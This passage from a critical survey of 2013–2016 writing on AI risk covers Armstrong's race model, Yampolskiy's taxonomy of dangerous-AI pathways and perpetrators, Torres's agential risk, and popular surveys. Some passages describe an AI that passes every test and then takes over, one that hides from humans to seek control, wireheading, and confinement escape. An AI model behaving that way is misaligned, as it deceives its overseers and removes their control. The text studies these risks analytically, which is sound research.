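These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that every team has the same enmity and acts to maximize its expected payoff, that each unit of precaution reduces speed by exactly one unit, and that the first AI determines the outcome, so coming second is worth nothing in itself. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader objected that teams might need some kinds of safety just to make an AI that works in the real world. A self-driving car, for example, has to avoid hitting walls. If so, cutting precautions would sometimes slow a team down,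 and the race would be less dangerous than in the model. The objection is weaker for failures that appear only after a team has won.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know nobody's, including their own. They thought the second case was close to the real position in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In the second case, each team weighs the better chance of winning that comes from taking fewer precautions against the greater risk of disaster if it wins.

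To compare the cases, suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The paper's formulas then give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 40% | 76% |
| Only its own | 73% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 60% | 80% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. A team has a reason to cut precautions if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and can see a rival close behind. The abstract's claim that danger increases as teams learn more is a little too simple, because in these examples it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. The paper includes such exceptions for cases where enmity and differences in capability are low.

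Adding teams makes every figure worse here. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The finding about information suggests that openness is risky when it reveals who is ahead. Barrat's proposed partnership, in which AI makers would share ideas about security, need not reveal that. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to make agreements. They mainly advised reducing enmity through joint projects and common aims, and usually encouraging teams to merge.

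### Where malice would enter the model

Nobody in the model has to be malicious, but a team might have a good reason for its enmity. If it believes that a rival would use a successful AI to enslave everyone, it may consider the rival's success as bad as a disaster, which puts its enmity, *e*, at 1. The team then tries to prevent this misuse by cutting its own precautions, which makes an accident more likely even if the rival plans no such thing.

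Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Such a team is easy to add when capabilities are public. However much the second team hates the leader, it can't take less than zero precautions, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 can stay in front with a safety level of about 0.2. The risk is 80%, the same as at *e* = 1, where the second team already takes no precautions.

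For anyone worried about misuse, a more serious gap is that the model includes only the teams' payoffs and leaves out everyone else. If two teams merge and build an AI that works perfectly, the model counts this as a success, even if the merged team then uses the AI to rule the rest of humanity. Merging removes the pressure to cut precautions, but it also removes a rival that might have prevented such a takeover. The paper's advice to merge therefore helps prevent accidents but could make concentration of power more likely, depending on who merges and who can check them afterwards.

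### The 2015 report

The Global Challenges Foundation published *12 Risks* in February 2015. Dennis Pamlin directed the project and Armstrong wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, which include AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. The AI section draws on both of Armstrong's earlier ideas. Extremely intelligent AIs "could not easily be controlled" by the groups that create them or by an international regulator, and teams racing to build them may neglect safety.

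Armstrong did give the first builders some importance. He wrote that if the first group to produce AI gains a large advantage, its decisions will matter more than the general international environment. If greater intelligence brings diminishing returns instead, many AIs of different abilities will probably exist, and AI-enabled warfare becomes possible. Human hostility therefore matters more if no single machine becomes all-powerful.

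Armstrong expected military research to produce AIs for military purposes, "but possibly with more safeguards than other designs". An army has good reason to want a weapon that doesn't turn on its own soldiers. But such safeguards make the weapon more obedient to the army and don't protect the people it is aimed at.

He came closest to discussing malevolent design when he warned that an arms race could produce AIs with "pernicious goals" or without safety precautions. The race paper explains only the missing precautions. Teams in its model may become reckless, but none wants its AI to have a bad goal. The pernicious goals need some other explanation, such as a government that builds an AI to destroy its enemies.

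Armstrong is more direct about deliberate harm in the same report's section on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. He lists "nanoterrorism" there and worries about small groups that could quickly build large arsenals. None of the twenty-one numbered factors in the AI section mentions terrorists or dictators.

In the section "Future Bad Global Governance", Armstrong warns that some groups may deliberately try to build a world dictatorship, out of self-interest or because they think it the best way to run the world. He cites the NSA's surveillance as proof that secret mass monitoring, an important component of potential totalitarianism, was already possible. *12 Risks* links AI and bad governance in general terms, since all the other risks are supposed to make bad governance worse, and new political systems may follow the creation of AI. But neither section's list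 of factors includes an AI that faithfully helps such a group take power.

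## Classifications of dangerous AI and of the people who might build it (2015–2016)

Armstrong warned that an arms race might produce AIs with pernicious goals, but the race he described doesn't explain why anyone would want such an AI. Roman Yampolskiy and Phil Torres approached that question by making lists. Yampolskiy listed the ways an AI can become dangerous and, with a co-author, the people who might make one dangerous on purpose. Torres listed the kinds of people who might destroy the world if they could, with or without AI. Such lists can't show how likely each case is, but they can draw attention to cases that other writers have passed over. Yampolskiy thought deliberate harm was the most important of these.

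### A book mostly about other things

Deliberate harm is a small part of Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), a 227-page book whose ten chapters, as Routledge lists them, cover a wide range of topics. In the first, he calls problems as hard as AI itself "AI-complete", starting with the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The second chapter surveys the kinds of mind that could exist, and the third discusses how someone who had built a superintelligence could prove they had done so without letting anyone steal it.

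Chapter four is about wireheading, a term Yampolskiy traces to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send a small current into the reward area of their brains. A machine might likewise learn to trigger its reward signal without doing its job. Chapter five covers the limits of self-improvement, and chapter six covers proposals for coping with superintelligence, from preventing its development to giving it a place in society. In chapter seven, Yampolskiy prefers safety engineering to teaching machines ethics, and he calls AGI research unethical in one section heading. Chapter eight is about confinement, and chapter nine presents a theory of efficiency. In the last chapter, he considers whether people can avoid the problem altogether.

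The book's headings only hint at people who want to do harm. A thief might want the superintelligence in chapter three, and two sections of chapter eight, "Hazardous Software" and "External Causes of Escape", sound as if they involve outsiders with bad intentions. In a 2012 article on confinement, Yampolskiy had used "hazardous software" to mean viruses, worms and spyware, and warned that such programs would pose entirely new risks if anyone gave them real intelligence. The book's section probably says much the same. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, a 2016 article in The Conversation, Yampolskiy called the book "a general introduction to some of the most important subproblems" of AI safety.

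Peter McCluskey, who describes himself on his blog Bayesian Investor as a stock market speculator, reviewed the book in August 2015 and called it strange. He had hoped to learn which kinds of software were likely to work, but instead found a claim that AIs would shrink their source code to run faster, which he thought no experienced programmer would believe. He wondered how convincing robots to worship humans as gods would differ from making them friendly. He easily rejected the hope that AIs would need humans' psychokinetic powers. Some chapters had first appeared as separate papers, and McCluskey was annoyed to find sentences that seemed identical to ones he had just read. He advised people to read other authors first.

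The library journal *CHOICE* highly recommended the book to undergraduates and professionals. Its verdict differs from McCluskey's because its reviewer valued the long bibliographies, while McCluskey wanted engineering judgment. Neither reviewer discusses malicious builders.

### Eight ways for an AI to become dangerous

Yampolskiy made his case about malice in two papers he wrote after the book. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) wrote that a machine becoming self-aware and rebelling, as in films, is probably the least likely way for a dangerous AI to appear. He arranged the alternatives in a grid by when the system became dangerous (before or after its makers deployed it) and by the cause (a person's deliberate act, a mistake, something in the surroundings, or the system's changes to itself). Each letter below is his code for a cell, followed by one of his examples.

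| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | **a.** A military builds robot soldiers | **b.** A hacker reverses the goal of a cancer-curing system, so that it tries to cause cancer |
| By mistake | **c.** Programmers give the system goals that conflict with human values | **d.** The system hears "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach" |
| Environment | **e.** Researchers obtain a complete AI from an alien radio signal | **f.** A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
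| Independently | **g.** An AI becomes self-aware while improving itself and pursues its own goals | **h.** An AI passes every test for years, then takes over |

Some cells matter much more than others. Yampolskiy conceded that cell f was highly unlikely, and a sensible engineer would not store a machine's friendliness in a single bit. He also said that most problems fit several cells and that the line between g and h is very blurry, since a system that keeps rewriting itself has no obvious moment of deployment. Both cells also overlap with c, because a programming mistake may cause a machine to acquire bad goals while improving itself.

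In the top row, "on purpose" refers to the act more than the motive. In cell a, Yampolskiy puts the army that wants a killer robot together with a programmer, a tester or "even janitor" who sabotages a safe product before its release. The army's robot is malevolent design, while the sabotage is closer to misuse, since the product's makers never meant to hurt anyone. Cell b includes hackers and people who give an AI criminal orders. It also includes activists who cause harm without intending to, by freeing a dangerous AI from its laboratory because they sincerely believe that intelligent beings should be free.

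The column matters for defence because a company can vet its staff and check its training data before release, but after release it has to control who gives the system orders. Yampolskiy expected this control to become harder. He predicted off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" design, in which the buyer would supply the purpose.

### The argument that malice is worst

Most AI safety research of the time dealt with poor design, but Yampolskiy argued that malevolent design was the field's most important problem. His reason, which he later repeated with Spellchecker, was that a malicious builder can include every accidental fault and add other harmful features. The worst system such a builder could make is therefore at least as bad as the worst accident.

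That much is logically sound. But the accident argument already ends in human extinction, so a malicious builder couldn't kill more people. He might cause more suffering first, which some people would consider worse than extinction. Otherwise, the worst case is much the same for malice and accident, and the comparison depends on how likely each is to lead to it.

In the original paper, purposeful design *can* include all other safety problems. In The Conversation, Yampolskiy wrote that it is "just as likely" to include them. This claim about frequency is more doubtful, because a malicious builder wants his system to work and would try to remove faults that might spoil his plan. He may do this badly, since a small secret project gets less testing than a commercial product, but Yampolskiy offers no evidence either way.

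A made-up example can show how the worst possible harm differs from expected harm, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose people build 1,000 powerful AI systems, ten of them malevolent, and harm is measured in arbitrary units.

| Invented example | Well-meant systems | Malevolent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Number built | 990 | 10 |
| Chance that one does serious harm | 5% | 50% |
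| Average harm when it does | 100 | 500 |
| Worst possible harm | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm from each system | 5 | 250 |
| Expected harm from all of them | 4,950 | 2,500 |

In this example, each malevolent system is fifty times as dangerous as a well-meant one, which is consistent with Yampolskiy's argument, but accidents do about twice as much harm overall. Cutting the chance of an accident from 5% to 2% would prevent more expected harm (2,970) than stopping all ten malicious projects. If twenty of the thousand systems were malevolent, the two totals would be almost equal. The ranking therefore depends on how many people try to build malevolent systems and how many succeed, and the taxonomy contains no estimate of either.

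Yampolskiy had some reason to expect many attempts. He wrote that militaries funded a majority of AI researchers, and he considered drones, robot soldiers and cyberweapons the main purposely dangerous machines at the time. A human still approved each killing, but Yampolskiy saw this as a logistical limit that an army could remove at any time. He also cited software that Swiss authorities had seized after it bought drugs and a fake passport. The military figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because armies also pay for research on translation and supply, and the people who commission a weapon may intend only to deter an attack.

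His other two points are stronger. Critics of AI safety research said that the predicted dangers were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. Yampolskiy replied that this objection doesn't apply to a machine built to be dangerous. He also quoted the philosopher John Searle, who found it easy to imagine "a conscious mind" programming robots to kill every human they could recognise. Searle did not think computers had motives of their own, so his example shows that someone can reject the accident argument entirely and still worry about malevolent design.

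Yampolskiy also called malevolent AI the hardest kind to defend against. Unlike a bug, a malicious builder can respond to whatever engineers do. In a paper with Federico Pistono, he expected such builders to protect their systems from safety researchers who tried to repair them. The builder's ability to respond is a better reason for his view than the claim that malevolent AI can have every other flaw too, because it would matter even if the system had no accidental faults.

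### Malevolent according to whom?

Yampolskiy's design mistakes include conflicts over which values an AI should enforce, though these aren't obviously mistakes. He imagines the Islamic State correctly building an AI to enforce Sharia law, and the West correctly building one to enforce liberal democracy. Each side might consider the other's AI malevolent. Better engineering would not settle the disagreement, because both systems would already do exactly what their makers wanted.

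The example has limits. People with very different moral codes would agree that a machine that kills everyone is dangerous, but they disagree more about AIs that govern, censor or punish. The builder of such an AI may sincerely deny any intention to harm, because he thinks the people he punishes deserve it or will benefit.

Yampolskiy wrote that until states recognise the purposeful creation of malevolent AI as a crime, "very little could be done to prevent this from happening." Such a law would be useful against a gang or a cult, mainly at the planning stage, since murder and computer fraud are already crimes. Police could act before a project had hurt anyone, and an employee would have a clear reason to report it. The law would do less about armies, which Yampolskiy considered the main builders of dangerous machines, because governments write the criminal law and few would declare their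 own weapons malevolent. A treaty would be more relevant, and Yampolskiy mentions the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban on weapons that select and fire on targets without human approval.

Yampolskiy also considered using AI as a defence. If an early superintelligence became a benevolent singleton (Bostrom's word for a single decision-making body at the highest level of the world), it might prevent anyone from developing a malevolent AI later. He thought this might work but was very likely to fail, because somebody might build the malevolent AI first or the singleton might not be powerful enough to stop every project. Wars between AIs could also be extremely dangerous for the people around them.

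His own example raises another objection. If the West and the Islamic State would each call the other's AI malevolent, they would also disagree about which singleton was benevolent. The losing side would experience the winner's singleton as an unchecked concentration of power, and everyone else might too if its makers had got its values wrong.

### Eleven kinds of perpetrator

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) named eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to create a malevolent AI. Pistono was an independent researcher who had written a book about automation and jobs. A grant from Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, paid for part of Yampolskiy's work.

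| Who | What they would want |
|---|---|
| Militaries | Dominance through cyberweapons and robot soldiers |
| Governments | Hegemony, control of people, or the fall of other governments |
| Corporations | A monopoly, by illegal means |
| Villains | To take over the world |
| Black hats (malicious hackers) | To steal information or resources, or to destroy computer infrastructure |
| Doomsday cults | The end of the world |
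| Depressed people | To commit suicide by AI |
| Psychopaths | A place in the history books |
| Criminals | Systems that take the risk and responsibility for them |
| AI risk deniers | To demonstrate that AI is not dangerous, without taking precautions |
| Unethical AI safety researchers | To justify their funding and keep their jobs |

It was fair to include safety researchers, since Yampolskiy was one himself. Deniers don't belong on a list of malevolent builders, because a denier who skips precautions and causes a disaster does so by accident. "Villains" doesn't identify a group that police could look for. The entry on depressed people gives no reason why someone who wanted to die would need an AI, or would want it to hurt anyone else. Yampolskiy left out villains and depressed people in the version in The Conversation, which lists nine kinds of people.

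Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote that the important thing was how common such attempts would be and how many people might make them, but they gave no estimates. Their table can make a lone psychopath and a national army look like comparable threats, although the army has money, computers and engineers, and may have legal permission. They also observed that people can find malevolent AI attractive without wanting human extinction. Wanting to subjugate a particular group, or merely to gain an advantage over someone, is enough, and those motives fit the militaries, governments and corporations at the top of the list quite well.

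They ranked the possible harms subjectively, from least bad to worst. The list starts with monopolies over resources such as land and water, then moves through control of governments, total surveillance, compulsory brain implants, enslavement, torture, human extinction and the destruction of the planet, and ends with dangers that no human could imagine. Most of the ranking is about domination, since everything from control of governments to enslavement could amount to power concentration. Accidents get less attention here than in Bostrom or Armstrong, because an indifferent machine has less reason to keep people alive and control them.

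The ranking is also unclear about who is in charge. At one point the damage depends on "whose bidding the system is doing", which makes the AI somebody's tool. Yet most of the discussion of politics and the economy describes a superintelligence that hides from humans and seeks control for itself. If it hides from its builder too, he has lost control of it and the disaster is partly an accident. But he is the one taking over the country if it obeys him, and people should ask who can stop him. Pistono and Yampolskiy seldom make clear which they mean, although the remedies would be quite different.

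In *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do*, Kelsey Atherton, who covers military technology for Popular Science, drew the consoling lesson from the paper that even the worst of these harms was nothing people hadn't already done or threatened to do to themselves. This is roughly true of coups and of extinction by nuclear weapons, though no government has yet abolished privacy of thought. But it is consoling only if the number of people able to do such things stays the same, because threats that once needed a state would be much more frightening if a small group could carry them out.

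### Open or closed code

Pistono and Yampolskiy thought that a malicious group would benefit from closed source code, which outsiders can't read. The group could work almost unseen, using copyright, patents, trade secrets or "national security" to avoid questions. They also appealed to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which implies that secrecy is a poor substitute for a sound design. They added that intelligence agencies had already tampered with closed software and hardware, sometimes without the manufacturer's knowledge. They considered closed software unethical for these reasons, but thought a worldwide ban extremely unlikely.

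Open code has the opposite problem, because if a laboratory publishes a safe AI, people who could never have built it may be able to make it malevolent. Pistono and Yampolskiy hoped that publication would still help, because historically more people had worked on fixing software than on attacking it. They admitted that terrorists and criminals sometimes succeed anyway, and wrote that the solution was unclear.

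Their hope applies better to attacks on honest users of open code than to misuse by people who have their own copy. When volunteers find a hole in a hospital's software, the hospital can install the correction and keep intruders from getting in that way. Someone who has downloaded the same program in order to misuse it won't install a correction that makes it safer. Openness elsewhere also wouldn't expose a malicious group that writes its own code and keeps it secret.

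Pistono and Yampolskiy considered the recent founding of OpenAI, then a nonprofit with more than $1 billion in pledges, a promising step. They particularly wanted it to watch for early malevolent AI, but said it was too early to tell how this would turn out. They also favored a board of experts to review research proposals and decide which might lead to AGI, though they expected the board to slow such work and thought it very unlikely to stop it. Like Yampolskiy's criminal law, the board could examine only projects that somebody submitted or discovered.

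### Whether to publish such research

Pistono and Yampolskiy justified their paper, subtitled *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, by analogy with computer security, where researchers publish weaknesses as well as protections and the exchange between ethical hackers and security experts keeps defences up to date. They knew of hundreds of papers on making AI safe but none on making it malevolent. In The Conversation, Yampolskiy compared himself to a medical researcher who studies how a disease spreads in order to fight it. He estimated that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers were fully immersed in safety problems and that very few of them took his approach.

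They left out any detail that would help wrongdoers, was not obvious, and could not be fixed quickly. They also asked other researchers to publish the solution to a problem before the problem itself.

*The map of agents which may create x-risks* takes the opposing view. The post lists the community that studies existential risks among the dangerous agents, because it might invent a new danger and inspire a terrorist who would never have thought of it. Pistono and Yampolskiy would find it hard to dismiss this worry, since their own list of harms includes a superintelligence that reveals dangerous information.

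The comparison with computer security is weakest on repair. Publishing a vulnerability makes sense when the owner can fix it before many people exploit it, and when everyone survives the first attacks. A few months after *Unethical Research*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker proposed a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", which holds that every security system eventually fails. They also warned that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. If both claims are right, defenders can't rely on learning from each attack. The medical comparison has a similar problem, because doctors can study existing diseases, but nobody in 2016 had a malevolent superintelligence to examine.

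The rule that solutions come first answers much of this objection, provided researchers follow it. But many of the problems in *Unethical Research* have no solution yet, so researchers would have to stay silent about them, which seems to rule out warnings like Yampolskiy's own. The paper probably did little harm, because it is far too general to help anyone build such a machine. For the same reason, it gives defenders few specific things to prepare for.

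### Who would push the button?

Torres started with the people and treated AI as one danger among several. *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016), an announcement from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes *The End* as mostly a survey of hazards, but one that also argues that the tools of mass destruction are "only half the picture" and that the other half is whoever might use them. This argument leads the book to apocalyptic religion, the subject of chapters 12 and 13 according to the table of contents that readers list on Goodreads.

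Torres developed the idea in three articles in 2016 and named the subject "agential risk". In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) asked readers to compare two worlds. In the first, nearly everybody has access to many weapons that could destroy the planet, but everybody is peaceful. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and the quarter of the people who have access to it are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous even though it has fewer weapons.

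Torres (2016) gives the fullest version in *Agential Risks*, asking who would push a "doomsday button" on purpose if everyone on Earth had one. Someone who wanted extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. Most states and terrorists don't meet both conditions. North Korea wants power and al-Qaeda wanted to change the world, and both goals require people to be alive afterwards. Even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group he expects to survive him.

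Torres found five types of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe:

- A superintelligence, which Torres counts as an agent with goals of its own, whereas a narrower AI is only a tool.
- People with private motives, such as a school shooter who wants to kill as many people as possible before dying.
- Ecoterrorists who think the Earth would be better off without people or without industry.
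- Religious terrorists, especially those who believe that the world must end before God can save it.
- Rogue states, which might impose a permanent dictatorship on everyone, though they would not choose extinction.

States can pose an existential risk because the term includes a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, which Torres calls stagnation. An example would be a worldwide tyranny that lasted until the Earth became unlivable. Torres also warns that a demagogue could capture a benevolent world government. The same could happen to Yampolskiy's benevolent singleton if people keep any power to change its orders.

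Both classifications cover the case of a programmer who deliberately builds a hostile superintelligence. Torres cites Yampolskiy on this case and treats the programmer, as well as the machine, as a risk, even though the machine would do the killing.

Torres's test also helps to sort Yampolskiy's eleven perpetrators. Only the doomsday cults clearly want extinction, and some of them expect to survive it. Militaries, governments, corporations, villains, hackers and criminals all want something they could enjoy only if other people survive, and so does the psychopath who wants a place in history. If the button instead gave its owner permanent power over everyone else, many of them might push it, including several with armies. Extinction through malice would therefore have to come from a few unusual people, while the danger of domination would come from more numerous and better-equipped ones.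 Better methods of making AI obedient would help those seeking domination far more than those seeking extinction, since a cult that wants everyone dead doesn't need to keep control of its AI.

Ambitious people might also destroy the world without wanting to. Torres gives the example of a state that uses so many weapons to win a war that civilisation doesn't survive. Because the state meant to fire the weapons, whether this is terror or error depends on the outcome it intended.

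### Evidence about motives

Torres uses case histories to show that agents of these types exist, but the reasoning is often thin. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder in a zoning dispute, armoured a bulldozer in 2004, knocked down buildings and then shot himself. In February, Torres (2016) used him in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* as an example of the mindset behind a death wish for humanity. By August, Torres was using him as a model for someone who might destroy civilisation without meaning to kill anybody, since sympathetic residents said he had tried not to hurt people. An attack that can illustrate two such different aims is poor evidence of what Heemeyer would have done with a doomsday button.

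Torres admits that single cases may seem too anecdotal, but argues that rare exceptions are the people to study when one person can destroy the world. That justifies looking for them, but it doesn't show that a man with a grudge against his town would extend it to the human race. *Agential Risks* also reports that no major sect has ever wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. Heaven's Gate, an American cult, killed thirty-nine of its own members. Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, expected its followers to survive the coming war.

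By December, Torres had added negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, because nobody would then be left to suffer. Torres presents negative utilitarians as a possible future threat and does not name any who have tried to do this.

### How many people have a button

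Torres also calculated the risk of an accident if 500 people out of ten billion had a doomsday button and each had a 1 percent chance per decade of pushing it by mistake. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that nobody pushed it would be 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so civilisation would have a better than 99 percent chance of ending within ten years. The 1 percent is an assumption, but the arithmetic is right, and it shows how quickly small individual risks add up.

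The same formula applies to malice. If a fraction *q* of people would push the button on purpose and *n* people have one, the chance that at least one of them pushes it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a million, which is another invented number, the risk is 0.05 percent with 500 buttons, 63 percent with a million, and over 99.99 percent with ten million.

Torres thought that agents mattered as much as technology, or more. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* claims that once even teenagers have dangerous technology, the number of people with access will matter and their exact motives won't. Considering how many people have access helps with this disagreement. If 500 people did, the authorities could vet each of them, and motives would matter a great deal. If ten million did, even an excellent vetting system would probably miss somebody. Pistono and Yampolskiy's dilemma over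 open code is partly about how many people should have access, since publishing a powerful AI lets more people use it.

However, an AI is less convenient than a button because it may fail, it may need expensive computers, and other people may have machines that can stop it. These obstacles make the real risk smaller than the formula suggests, though nobody in 2016 knew by how much.

Torres's own remedies focus on the people: making humans more moral, with drugs or genetic engineering, and more intelligent, so that they make fewer mistakes. Governments could also study which kinds of people would choose which kinds of weapon. Only this study could be ready soon, and it depends on judging motives more reliably than the case histories allow. One hostile reader on Goodreads accused *The End* of wanting schools to "brainwash kids" into the beliefs Torres approved of. The accusation is harsh, but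 any plan to improve everyone's morals requires somebody to decide what good morals are, and Yampolskiy's example of the Islamic State and the West raises the same problem.

### What they thought later

Torres (2023) later revised the scheme in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorting dangerous agents by what they aim to do, since people with different motives can share an aim. The four aims are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to set off global violence, and to cause extinction. Torres recommended combining this approach with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts by identifying who would be most responsible if a catastrophe happened, and these might well be people who never wanted one.

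Yampolskiy's views changed less. In October 2016 he and Spellchecker predicted that premeditated malevolent incidents would become more frequent and severe in proportion to AI's capabilities. Yampolskiy (2023), in *人工智能领域的安全、防御与未来*, a set of webinar slides in English and Chinese, still presented the eight cells and ranked purposeful malice as the most dangerous kind of AI. The Chinese translation also repeats a probable misprint from the paper with Spellchecker, which says malevolent design leads to "direct" consequences where The Conversation has "direst".

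His later books include *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. If superintelligence is indeed uncontrollable, that is bad for most of the perpetrators he lists as well as for everyone else. A government could not count on using it to rule, nor a corporation on using it to keep a monopoly.

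## Surveys of the future for general readers (2015)

Torres grouped dangerous people by motive, whereas Calum Chace organised *Surviving AI* (2015) by how intelligent the machine is, so his book has no obvious place for people who want to do harm. According to one Goodreads reader, it has nine chapters in four parts, on narrow AI (software that is good at one kind of task, such as a search engine), AGI, superintelligence, and "friendly" AI (advanced AI that is safe for people).

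*Surviving AI* is short. The audio version lasts a little over four hours, and Babelcube's listing for translators, *Surviving AI by Calum Chace*, gives a length of 61,578 words. Chace devoted most of the book to superintelligence because it could result in extinction. That left fewer than 31,000 words for everything else, including the history of AI, its current uses, a short story, unemployment and weapons. He could name a danger but had little room to discuss it. One reader enjoyed the book but said it left him hungry, as after a light meal, and went on to Bostrom.

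### Where Chace put the human dangers

*New book*, in which Chace announced that he had finished the book, lists killer robots and job losses among the short- and medium-term risks. AGI comes afterwards, with questions about whether and when people can create one and whether they will like it.

That makes autonomous weapons a near-term danger, and more than a nuisance. Chace's near term could last decades, since he told Sophie Roell in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that AGI might be four to eight decades away. An army that had bought robot soldiers in the meantime would probably want cleverer ones once AGI existed. These would be more dangerous to the army's enemies, and would also endanger the army itself if they didn't obey orders.

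Chace wrote the short story to show how AI would improve daily life, and at least one reader finished it excited. A woman named Julia spends a day with a digital assistant that wakes her at the best point in her sleep cycle, reminds her of people's personal profiles and coaches her on her body language during a meeting. A drone puts her groceries in the boot of her parked car. These services also amount to surveillance, because they need software that records how she sleeps, where she is, whom she meets and how she behaves with them. The same record would be useful to a jealous husband or a secret police force. Another reader complained in 2024 that the book covered privacy only lightly, though that reader may have read a later edition.

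None of the book's four parts is about crime. The 2015 edition has no index, as one reader pointed out, so it is hard to check whether it mentions fraudsters or burglars in passing.

People with bad intentions tend to drop out of these accounts once AGI arrives. In the interview with Roell, Chace retold Bostrom's best-known example, in which the owner of a paperclip company develops the first AGI and its goal is to maximise production. Because people consist of atoms, it turns them into paperclips, and then does the same to the rest of the universe. Like Barrat's Busy Child, it hates nobody. If the AGI obeyed its owner, however, he would be alive, he would have the only AGI in the world, and he could ask it for something other than paperclips. The story leaves out what he might do with such extraordinary power.

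Chace's remedies have the same gap. He wanted many more clever people to work on friendly AI, and thought that nobody could successfully ban AI research in 2015. He suggested that perhaps in a decade or two a "Sputnik moment" would make it obvious that AGI was close. If friendly AI was lagging, people could then ban the specific research that AGI needed. The hungry reader wanted this passage cut for its many uses of "perhaps" and "might", which seems harsh, since Chace was admitting that nobody knew the date. A more serious problem is that the ban would require the leading company or army to stop just when it was closest to winning. Research on friendly AI also does nothing to restrain a builder who would prefer an obedient AI.

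### Shanahan's last two chapters

Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015) is another short survey with a similar structure. Its seven chapters cover, in order, routes to AI, brain emulation (copying a brain in software), engineering, superintelligence, consciousness, "The Impact of AI" and "Heaven or Hell". None of the titles mentions crime, war or surveillance, although the last two chapters could cover all three. One epigraph, from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, is about the machine's intentions: "Real motive problem, with an AI."

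In one passage, Shanahan describes a harm that is harder to blame on anyone. He writes that a singularity would throw into question what it means to be an individual, to be alive, to be conscious, and "to be part of the social order". The last item includes deliberate harm, since a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would certainly upset the social order, but it also includes a machine that ruled kindly or one that let people copy their minds.

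### Nearly two hundred answers to one question

John Brockman's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015) is a collection that grew out of a question his website, Edge, put to scientists and writers. Their replies appear in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), and MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) counts nearly 200 contributors. A short introduction to the question mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence and Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race, so contributors who were more afraid of people had to move away from the topic it set.

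Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and its effects, distinguished accident from malevolent design in the first paragraph of his essay, which runs to a few hundred words and also appeared on his blog, Rough Type. He predicted that machines would go on doing "the bidding of their human programmers" and would not leap beyond people intellectually. This reassured him about robot uprisings, but he warned that mindless machines could still do great damage, either because of flaws in their programming or "through the deliberate aims of their programmers".

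Carr's main example is an accident. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital switched on a new program with a bug. The programmers took forty-five minutes to find and fix it, and by then the program had made more than four million deals, or about 1,500 a second. The $7 billion of mistaken trades nearly bankrupted the firm. This is good evidence that software can do harm faster than people can stop it, and a saboteur could exploit the same speed.

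Carr's evidence about deliberate aims is weaker. He mentions social networks that had secretly run psychological tests on their members by altering their feeds. The companies acted on purpose, but Carr doesn't say what harm the tests did. He is more persuasive about secrecy, arguing that because people can't see the code, they can't see its makers' motives either, which leaves them open to hidden surveillance and manipulation. He expected the potential for abuse to grow as computers got better at monitoring people and shaping what they do. His account of future misuse left out superintelligence, reasonably, because he didn't expect it.

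In *When Thinking Machines Break The Law*, the computer security specialist Bruce Schneier (2015) discusses the Swiss shopping program that Yampolskiy had cited as having bought drugs and a fake passport. Schneier explains that two artists gave the program $100 in bitcoin each week to buy a random item from an anonymous black market. He says most of its purchases were harmless, such as fake designer jeans and a pair of trainers. He asks what people should do when a machine breaks the law.

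The artists' case is hard to classify. They never ordered drugs, but they chose a black market and let a program pick from it at random, and anyone who does that can guess what might arrive. Someone who did want drugs could set up the same program and call the result art. Misuse becomes easier to pass off as an accident as programs decide more for themselves.

Other contributors wrote about institutions. One reply on Edge compares thinking machines to corporations and governments, which people built, depend on for food, and no longer fully understand or control. According to the essay, democracies already serve corporations better than individuals, and thinking machines will be like that, "only more so". Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, titled his essay "He Who Pays the AI Calls the Tune".

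A collection like this can include worries that a single author might miss, but its contributors don't have to answer each other. Carr didn't have to consider what his programmers would do with a superintelligence, and a contributor who feared superintelligence could leave out the question of who might own it.

### Starting from the criminals

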